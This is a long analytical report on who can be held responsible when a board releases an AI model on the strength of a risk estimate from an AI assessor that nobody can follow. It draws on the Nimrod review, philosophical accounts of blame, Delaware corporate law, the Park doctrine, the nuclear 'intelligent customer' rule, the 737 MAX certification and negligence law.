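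| Gap | What is missing | Who faces it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what she intended, knew or controlled | The developer, the auditor and the board, since none of them could have found the assessor's mistake |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The developer's engineers and the directors, who cannot tell an injured person why this model seemed safe |
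| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decision to a public forum | The regulator, when a legislature asks why it accepted the figure |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Mainly the auditor and the board, if each assumes that someone else has done the checking |

An organisation can address the last gap before anything goes wrong by telling one named person to look for evidence against release and giving her the time and authority to do it. It cannot close the gaps in explanation this way, because no amount of diligence would enable the engineers or the regulator to explain the analysis. The culpability gap is harder to judge because it depends on how much ignorance excuses. An inquiry into a military aircraft had to decide this for a chain of people who had relied on one another.

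### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause of the fire was fuel that had leaked onto a very hot pipe. Designers had created this danger in stages between about 1969 and 1989.

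The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate. Much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concerns the Nimrod's safety case, which was meant to find such dangers. The defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two parts between 2001 and 2004, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third by 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

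BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the project team signed off without reading them carefully. The team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and graded H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that the explosion risk had been graded "improbable" and should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

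Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that officials had signed off the supposedly complete Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the document existed.

Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Relying on the assessor's 300 clean records is the same kind of reasoning. The Nimrod's record was not even clean, with fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

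### How the review named people

The Ministry of Defence had a severe many-hands problem. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said the ministry's organisation and rules were so complicated that it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. He still criticised ten people by name. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ.

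The review judged people by the jobs they held. It accused Baber of a "fundamental failure of leadership" for not taking reasonable care before he signed. It criticised the officer under him for handing the whole project to a civilian who was too inexperienced to run it. It said this civilian should never have been in that position, but still blamed him for covering up things he had overlooked. QinetiQ's task manager had signed off reports, or approved their signing, without reading them.

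Two of the ten were four-star officers who had run defence logistics while the organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The review's chapter on those years, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how budgets and reorganisations distracted people from safety. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. The chapter concludes that these pressures "go some way to explaining (whilst not excusing)" his failures and those of the officer under him. In its account, an organisation and a person within it can both be at fault.

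Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review had no statutory powers. It could not fine or dismiss anyone, so its main sanction was publicity.

### If nobody could have understood the documents

Haddon-Cave could blame people for not reading the report because reading it would have shown them that many hazards were still marked "Open". He concluded that proper care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Suppose instead that an AI assessor had graded hazard H73 "Tolerable" through an analysis that no human could follow. A manager who studied every page would have known no more about whether the grade was right than a manager who signed the report unread. The manager who did not read it would still have been careless, but his carelessness would not have caused the deaths.

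Many of the review's other criticisms would still apply. BAE Systems could still have misled its customer about how much work it had finished, and the project team could still have given the job to someone without the experience for it. People could have asked ground crews about leaking fuel without following the assessor's analysis, and the answers would have given them a reason they could understand to doubt the grade. Investigators in the invented case should look for warnings that people could understand, such as complaints from early users or disputes over what counted as a serious incident, and find out who ignored them.

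On a stricter view, obscurity is itself a fault. Haddon-Cave listed "obscure language" among the failings of military safety cases, and recommended that future ones be short, easy to understand and written in-house. By that standard, a board does wrong simply by signing an analysis nobody can follow. But the Nimrod's engineers could have written a clear safety case without losing anything. If a readable analysis of the new model would be much less accurate than the assessor's, insisting on one might lead to deaths, and it is less obvious that the board should be blamed for using the better estimate.

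### Choosing to decide in ignorance

The main reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for their own ignorance, or for acting despite it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know about the danger only because he has not read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separated the earlier choice that left him ignorant from the later act that did the harm. He is to blame for the earlier choice if he ought to have read the journal. It is harder to decide whether he is also to blame for the injury, because another doctor might leave the same issue unread and never treat such a baby.

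Unlike this doctor, the directors had no article to read, so they cannot be at fault for failing to understand the analysis. But they knew they did not understand it, whereas the doctor thought he knew what he was doing. They are more like another doctor, who gives a patient a drug she knows is untested. She cannot plead ignorance, because she chose to act in spite of it. Whether she acted wrongly depends on how ill the patient was, what else she could have tried, and whether the patient agreed to the risk.

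The same questions apply to the board, and the answers depend partly on the model's benefits. If the first-year benefit is $1 billion, the directors, like the regulator, could justify release only by trusting the assessor's figure. If they voted for release without looking for better evidence, their decision was reckless, and would have been even if no incident had followed.

If the benefit is $3 billion, the 300 clean records could justify release on their own, provided the new model resembles the earlier systems. The directors would still have to explain their choice to the people it harmed. But they might not deserve blame, because taking a justified risk is not wrong even when it turns out badly. Smith's idea therefore closes the gap only for reckless approvals.

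It also applies to a director who has read a fluent summary and sincerely believes she understands the analysis. She is closer to Smith's original doctor, because she doesn't know she is ignorant. She may be to blame if she could easily have discovered her ignorance, for example by trying to explain the analysis to a sceptical colleague.

### Does a gap matter?

Some philosophers, such as Peter Königs in 2022, question whether the remaining gap in responsibility is a problem. When an unprecedented earthquake destroys a well-built bridge, people grieve and rebuild, and they don't think it is a moral problem that nobody is to blame. Perhaps an incident that follows a careful approval is the same kind of misfortune.

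Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are concerned that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, that victims may find it harder to get compensation, and that people's anger may have no proper target, which can lead them to look for a scapegoat. Königs's view addresses the concern about compensation well, because the law can make a company pay without proof that it foresaw the harm. It addresses the concern about incentives less well, because opaque evidence, unlike an earthquake, is something a developer can choose to produce. If opaque evidence gives everyone a good excuse, and readable evidence leaves a record of who ignored what, a developer has a reason to prefer opaque evidence even when it is no more accurate.

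Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there was a gap. He argued that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can ask who should correct a fault as well as who deserves blame for it. After the incident, the developer could withdraw the model, and the regulator could suspend every other permit that depended on the same assessor. These duties are sensible and enforceable. But correcting the assessor may be impossible if nobody can find its mistake, and the people it harmed may want more than a promise to do better.

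### Companies and volunteers

Perhaps investigators should hold the company responsible instead of looking for a person to blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. In 2021 List compared AI systems with such groups, since both can act in ways that no individual decided on.

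A company that develops AI and has a board, a safety team and a procedure for stopping releases clearly faces a choice and controls it. Blaming the company also avoids dividing the fault among a hundred employees. It is less clear that the company understood the risk, because nobody in it did. One could count the assessor as part of the company, as one might count an expert employee. The company would then have relied on its own faulty judgement and could not use the assessor as an excuse. That seems fair if the company built and trained the assessor, but less fair if the regulator required it to use somebody else's.

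Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can sometimes close a gap in responsibility by choosing to take it on, much as someone who makes a promise acquires a new duty. A doctor could tell a patient that she will answer for any mistake a diagnostic system makes, even one she could not have prevented. If the system then harmed him, she would owe him an explanation, an apology and perhaps help, although she had done nothing wrong.

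The board could make such a commitment publicly before it voted. This would at least give injured people someone to approach, and directors might look harder at a decision they had agreed to answer for. But people may refuse to volunteer, and those with the most to lose probably will refuse. Making a commitment also doesn't give someone the knowledge or money needed to keep it. A director who had promised an explanation still could not explain the assessor's analysis, and a developer with $20 billion cannot pay for $200 billion of damage.

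### The person nearest the machine

A person can also take the blame without having agreed to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a complicated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so operators thought it had closed. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the information in the control room was misleading.

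A developer could deliberately create a crumple zone by appointing a "responsible officer" to sign every approval, giving her two days to review each one, and overruling her whenever she objected. After an incident, the developer could name her to reporters as the person responsible. To judge whether she deserved the blame, investigators would need to find out whether she could have delayed the release, whether anyone had withheld information from her, and what happened to the last person who refused to sign.

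The Nimrod review guarded against this danger by examining the conduct of senior people as well as junior ones. Haddon-Cave warned in 2013 that "it is easy to blame the guy with the screwdriver". His review criticised the inexperienced safety manager, the officer who had delegated the work to him, the team leader above that officer, and the two commanders who had imposed the cuts.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

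Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI systems, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility among the members exists. They compare their theorem with Arrow's, which showed that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They lay down four axioms:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can bear any responsibility for it.
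- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can exceed the probability that she could have given to the outcome, considering what she did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems react to one another. Suppose the developer uses an AI agent to repair the new model. The assessor examines each repair, the auditor comments on the assessment, and the board sends the agent new instructions. The four members of this loop, two of them AI systems, continue until none of them makes further changes.

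Each AI system has a level of autonomy between 0 and 1. It is the product of two quantities, which measure how often the system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes she could not work out from her own beliefs. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop, and |C| the number of members. The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop react to one another. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can be responsible for these.
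2. Every member's prediction of such an outcome depends on an AI system that she cannot fully predict, so her foresight is at most 1 − *a*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, her share is also at most 1 − *a*, and all the shares together come to at most |C| × (1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if |C| × (1 − *a*) is less than 1. This happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/|C|.

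For the loop of four, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

| Lowest autonomy in the loop | Most that each member can bear | Most that all four can bear | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.20 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 60% |

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that more audits would not help, because an audit does not change what the members could have foreseen. Making the AI systems easier to predict would help, and so would breaking the loop. The theorem does not cover one-way chains like the original approval, in which the assessor reported to the developer, the developer to the auditor and the auditor to the board, so it leaves open whether anyone was responsible in that case. The paper's computer experiments, on 3,000 invented groups, test only whether the model is internally consistent.

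The threshold also rises as the loop grows, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, so a company could escape the theorem by adding people. But Thompson's problem gets worse with each added person, which suggests that the theorem measures something else.

### Should anyone accept the axioms?

The contradiction depends mainly on two conditions, both of which are doubtful. One limits each party's share of responsibility to what that party could foresee, and the other requires the shares to add up to the whole. The non-vacuity condition is not needed.

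Foresight matters to blame, but the probability of an outcome does not limit how responsible someone can be for it. A drunk driver may have less than a 1% chance of killing someone on a particular journey, but if he does, nobody thinks he is less than 1% responsible. He is to blame because he knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it.

Taken literally, the ceiling would excuse almost everyone from almost every rare disaster. If all four members of the loop had put the chance of an incident at 1 in 1,000, together they could bear at most 0.4% of the responsibility. The same would apply to four engineers at a chemical plant with no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that acceptable divisions always exist below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, and for a rare accident it does not.

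If two people together push a stranger off a bridge, each can be fully to blame for his death. The completeness axiom rules this out because it requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by citing the legal rule that each of several defendants can owe the whole of an indivisible loss. That rule seems to count against the axiom, because two defendants who each owe everything have shares that add up to 2. The total can also be less than 1, as when lightning kills a careful hiker and nobody is responsible. An inquiry that required the shares to add up to 1 would then have to blame someone innocent.

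Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weaker requirements. If people had to assign only 80% of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of four would rise from 0.75 to 0.8. If it were enough that the group as a whole had caused the outcome, the contradiction would disappear. This second change would bring their view close to List's, although they would still have to say what a group owes when none of its members foresaw the harm.

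Completeness makes more sense for money. The $200 billion loss is a fixed amount, and the people who suffered it will bear whatever part no defendant pays.

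## What must the person who signs the approval understand?

Philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses someone. Courts and regulators have had to settle the question in practice, because directors, executives and officials constantly approve things based on work they could not have done themselves. The rules vary widely. A company director may usually trust an expert, an American food executive can be convicted over an infestation he thought his staff were dealing with, and the operator of a British nuclear plant must understand whatever it buys.

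### Directors who rely on experts

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so suppose the developer is too. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the board in charge of the company and requires every director to be a "natural person", so the AI assessor could not be a director. Under subsection (e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on any other person the company selected with reasonable care. They must reasonably believe the subject is within that other person's expert competence. A board with no AI specialist can use this protection when it relies on managers and outside advisers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Oversight of AI* (2026).

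The best-known limit on directors' reliance on reports comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's chief executive called a board meeting and announced that he had found a buyer for the company. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes how the directors approved the sale after two hours, relying solely on his account of it. The price was almost 50% above the market price, but nobody had valued the company or asked how he had arrived at the figure. The court held the directors personally liable for gross negligence. It ruled that reliance had to be in good faith and not "blind", and that the chief executive's talk did not count as a report they could rely on, partly because he barely knew the terms of the agreement.

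An officer who presented the assessor's 1 in 1,000 to the board would have a similar weakness, because she could report the number accurately but not say how the assessor had reached it.

The directors would still be unlikely to pay anything. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* calls that case the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness. The state legislature responded by letting companies adopt charter clauses that remove such damages, except in cases of bad faith, and these clauses are now standard.

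### Can an AI assessor be the expert?

The wording of the Delaware statute weighs against protecting a director who relies on an AI system, because it lets directors rely on a "person" and no legal system treats an AI system as one. California's statute has the same difficulty, since it covers reports by officers, employees, lawyers, accountants and "other persons", according to a National Law Review discussion of whether the statute protects a director who relies on AI.

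The developer's lawyers could try to get round this by arguing that the directors relied on the company that built the assessor, which is a legal person, or on the officer who presented the result. Either argument then depends on what that company or officer was competent to say. An engineer may be an expert on how she trained the assessor but not on whether its estimate for this model is right.

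Suppose a court accepted one of these arguments. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a severance payment of about $140 million at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways in which shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance. Three of them would matter here:

- The directors did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
- Nobody took reasonable care in selecting the expert, and the directors were at fault for that.
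- The board overlooked something so important and obvious that it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

The 300 clean records would help the directors with the first item. Selecting the assessor carefully would take more work, such as testing it on problems with known answers, comparing it with rival systems and finding out who could alter it. A developer that used the assessor it had built would struggle to show that it had selected anything. The last item is the most dangerous for the board, because the directors could easily have learned that the clean records do not support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. They would probably be protected if they had instead relied on a statistician for the 1% bound, because she is a person and the subject is within her competence.

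Legal scholars see risks for boards both in relying on AI and in ignoring it. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to directors only where AI tools inform human judgement rather than replace it. Otherwise, they think, the law would protect directors who had abdicated their responsibility. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, expect that directors who decide without AI may come to look uninformed, as the Trans Union board did. On their view, a board that ignored the assessor could be at fault. But they add that predictions are of little use where there is no relevant data. They also note that in some experiments people tended to accept AI advice completely, especially on questions involving many numbers. A board deciding on a new kind of model is exposed to both problems.

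### The duty to keep watch

Directors must also find out what is going on in their company. Chancellor William Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under the rule that grew out of it, directors are liable if they never set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is difficult, but if they succeed, the charter clauses do not protect the directors.

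For a long time such claims almost always failed. Then Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no process for hearing about it, although the company "nominally complied" with federal rules, according to Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks*. Managers decided for themselves what to tell the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) let the case go ahead. As JD Supra explains, the court held that a board must try to inform itself about anything "essential and mission critical" to the business.

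A Delaware judge applied the same rule to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the directors' insurers settled it for $237.5 million.

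A frontier developer could meet this duty without anyone understanding the assessor, but it would need a safety committee, regular reports and a way for staff to raise alarms. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors need not understand a model's internal mechanics, but must make a good-faith effort to have people validate and supervise it. Directors have not ignored a warning if it never reached them, but they can be at fault if they ignore signs that the monitoring itself has failed. Matera notes that a fall in the number of alerts may be as worrying as a rise. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) published a similar minimum, which is that directors must understand where the firm uses AI to control its risks and why it matters there.

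These are predictions about what judges will do. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Directors also owe this duty to the company, so shareholders bring the claims and any money goes to the company. A hospital that the new model had disabled could not sue under it.

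### Officers who did not know

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1971 federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, learned that the manager in charge was dealing with the problem, and believed he could do nothing more that would help. Inspectors came back in March 1972 and found rodents again. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

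The Supreme Court upheld Park's convictions in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the federal food and drug law, prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not need to show that he had intended the violation or taken part in it. The Court left him one defense, that preventing or correcting the violation had been impossible. Park could not use it, partly because an earlier warning about a warehouse in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt the people he was relying on.

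The penalties can be more serious than $250. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company made thousands of people ill with salmonella. Two of its executives pleaded guilty under the same doctrine and were each sentenced to three months in prison, although neither admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

If Congress made it an offence of this kind to release a model that causes a serious incident, the opacity of the evidence would barely help the developer's chief executive. Even if she proved that nobody could have found the assessor's mistake, compliance was not impossible, because she could have refused to release the model. No such offence exists, and American courts apply the doctrine mainly to food, drugs and pollution. A good reason for caution about extending it is that an executive who can go to prison for a mistake that no care would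 have revealed has an incentive to refuse every release, including those that would save lives.

British financial regulators judge senior bank managers by the steps they took, a standard between requiring knowledge and requiring results. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of her responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her if they prove she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime started.

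A case from TSB, a British bank, shows what reasonable steps can involve when someone else does the work. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts for weeks. A supplier in the same corporate group had built and run the system, relying on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to find out what that assurance was based on, though the regulator did not expect him to check the code himself.

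An officer who signed off the assessor's estimate could ask the questions Abarca should have asked, about who had tested the system, on what, and how they knew. She would soon reach a question nobody could answer. The regime does not settle what she should reasonably do then, but a regulator would probably expect her to tell the board and to ask for a delay if the decision depended on the answer.

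### What prosecutors will ask for

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that because a company can act only through people, prosecutors normally have to show that at least one employee met every element of the offence, including the mental one. This could favour a company that uses an AI system for analysis its employees would otherwise do. If the company sells a product after an engineer discovers that it will defraud customers, at least one employee knew about the fraud, but there may be no such employee if only an AI system had discovered it.

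On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on companies' use of AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the memorandum: "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term a September executive order told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", so the memorandum covers ordinary business software as well as frontier models. Delegating a task to AI does not shield a company or its staff from criminal law, but an AI system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make anyone a criminal, because somebody responsible must still have had the required state of mind.

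That can include wilful blindness. In a 2011 patent case about deep fryers, the Supreme Court defined it as believing a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A director who suspected the new model was helping criminals and told staff not to run the test that would show it could meet this definition. Merely failing to understand the assessor's analysis would not meet it, because the director would not have avoided anything she could have learned.

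Blanche also told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around its use of AI, and of what the system did. Robinson reports that prosecutors are to ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across different systems, and whether it was reasonable to choose a service that stores no prompts or outputs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors will also consider how well the company's leaders appear to understand the risks of AI and whether they have suitable controls. Prosecutors may give credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent a crime.

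The memorandum creates no new legal duties and requires no particular kind of record. It guides prosecutors who already suspect a crime, and it does not cover a careless release that breaks no criminal law. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the memorandum, it quoted Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its task force on the subject. He urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

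A developer could give a prosecutor every record requested and still be unable to explain the approval. It could keep every file the assessor received, every figure the assessor returned and every objection from the security chief. An investigator could then establish exactly who had relied on the estimate and what they had been told. The records would be most useful for catching people who had lied about the assessor or hidden a warning.

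### Nuclear operators must be "intelligent customers"

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects more of the companies it licenses. A nuclear operator may hire contractors to design equipment or write parts of its safety case, but it remains responsible for safety and must be an "intelligent customer" for their work. Its own staff must know what the company needs and why, specify it, supervise the contractor, and review the result technically before relying on it. The operator does not need to be able to do the work itself, but it needs enough in-house experts to meet these requirements, and inspectors can check whether it has them.

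The rule addresses a failure that also occurred with the Nimrod aircraft, when the defence ministry accepted a contractor's safety case without reading it carefully. An operator relying on an AI assessor's analysis could not meet the rule, however hard it tried, because none of its staff could review the analysis.

Nuclear engineers may be able to use AI they do not understand if they understand the system around it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the nuclear regulator, accepts that many AI systems make decisions opaquely and that testing has limits. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. For example, an AI system might adjust a pump while a simple device, which engineers fully understand, stops the pump if the pressure gets too high. The engineers could then show that the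 plant was safe even if the AI made a mistake. The same approach would not work for a risk estimate used to decide whether to release a model, unless another safeguard would limit the damage if the estimate was wrong.

### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

Regulators also rely on the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

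The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During testing, the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds.

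The transport department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not know about it. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, in October 2018. An international panel had found in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents.

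After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

People at Boeing understood MCAS, so the FAA could have understood it by asking for the right documents and giving them to the right engineers. Congress tried to make this more likely with a 2020 law that requires the FAA's own staff to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system. A similar law on AI would help where a developer understood its model better than the regulator did, but it would be impossible to comply with if nobody could identify the assessor's assumptions.

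American law gives people harmed by a regulator's ignorance little chance of compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that victims of aircraft accidents could not sue the government over the FAA's decision to rely on manufacturers and check only some of their work, because Congress had left such choices to the agency. In 1988 it allowed a suit over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without first receiving test data the law required. An official's failure to understand the data therefore does not by itself expose the government to a claim, though skipping a mandatory step can.

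### Understanding, reliance and results

Only the nuclear rule clearly requires people who rely on technical work to understand it. Most of the other rules require them to rely on it reasonably, and they can be punished under the *Park* doctrine even if their reliance was reasonable.

| Rule | What the person must do | If nobody could have followed the assessor's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware reliance on experts | Rely in good faith on a competent person, chosen with care | Protection is doubtful for the 1 in 1,000 figure; damages are unlikely anyway |
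| Delaware duty of oversight | Set up reporting on critical risks and respond to warnings | The directors can still comply |
| *Park* | Prevent the violation, unless that was impossible | No excuse, since the officer could have refused release |
| Senior Managers Regime | Take reasonable steps | Depends on what she asked and what she did about the answers |
| Federal crimes that require knowledge | Avoid taking part knowingly or through wilful blindness | Usually a good defence |
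| Intelligent customer | Understand and review the contractor's work | The operator may not rely on the analysis |
| FAA delegation since 2020 | Check key assumptions before delegating | Officials could not complete the check |

Some of these rules give developers more reason to prefer opaque evidence, because directors who ignore a warning they can understand risk being found to have acted in bad faith or with guilty knowledge. The intelligent customer rule removes that incentive, because under it being unable to review the work is a reason not to use it.

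Extending the nuclear rule to AI developers would have a drawback. Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform in effect demands a breach, and that the person given the task becomes a moral crumple zone. That would happen if the law ordered a named officer to understand the assessor's analysis but let the company release the model whether or not the officer did. The law could avoid this by barring the company from counting the analysis in favour of release until someone on its staff could review it. The developer in the invented case would then have to argue from the 300 records alone, even if the assessor was right.

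## Can liability without fault hold a developer to account for what it did not understand?

People injured by a model rarely get money under the rules for directors and officials, so they would have to sue the developer. To win a negligence claim, they would need to prove that the developer had been careless. Under *strict liability*, the developer would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had not been careless, so it could not defend itself by saying that nobody understood the evidence.

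### What a negligence court would have to decide

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured her as a result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under American tort law (the law of civil claims for injuries).

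Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant who left out a precaution was careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident that it would have prevented, and L is the loss from such an accident.

Suppose the developer in the invented case could have paid independent engineers to check the new model by methods that people can follow. The check would have cost $100 million and cut the first-year risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. It would have saved

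(1/1,000 − 1/5,000) × $200 billion = $160 million

in expected harm, so by Hand's formula a developer that skipped it was careless.

The court would first have to establish those numbers, and the 1 in 1,000 risk comes from an analysis nobody can follow. Assuming the check removes four-fifths of the risk, however large that risk is, it is worth $100 million only if the risk is above 1 in 1,600. The people suing could hold the developer to its own assessor's figure. They could also point out that the 300 clean records do not rule out a risk of 1%, at which the check would save $1.6 billion. But they would still have to prove how well the check would have worked on this model.

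They must also show that the check would probably have prevented the incident that injured them. They could show this for a check that prevents 80% of incidents, but never for one that prevents 40%, even if that check cost $1 million and saved $80 million in expected harm. Courts sometimes compensate people for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases.

A court can avoid some of these calculations by comparing the developer with its competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts consult them when deciding what reasonable practice is. If every other leading developer had bought the check, a jury could easily blame the one that had not. But if all the developers relied on AI assessors, the comparison would help the defendant. Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without working radios,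 that a whole industry can be careless. To find that developers were careless to rely on AI assessors, a court would have to judge how good the assessors are.

Negligence law can still deal with mistakes that people could have recognised, such as treating 300 clean records as proof that a risk is as low as 1 in 1,000. It works badly against a developer that made no such mistake, did what its competitors did, and relied on an assessor that turned out to be wrong.

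### How the rule changes the developer's decision

Assume for now that the developer could pay $200 billion, although it has only $20 billion, and that it would owe compensation for every kind of loss. The table shows what it would expect to pay under three rules. In the last row, courts cannot judge the evidence, and they blame the developer after 30% of incidents whether or not it bought the check.

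| Rule | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 million | $100 million + $40 million = $140 million | Yes |
| Negligence, applied accurately | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with blame after 30% of incidents | $60 million | $100 million + $12 million = $112 million | No |

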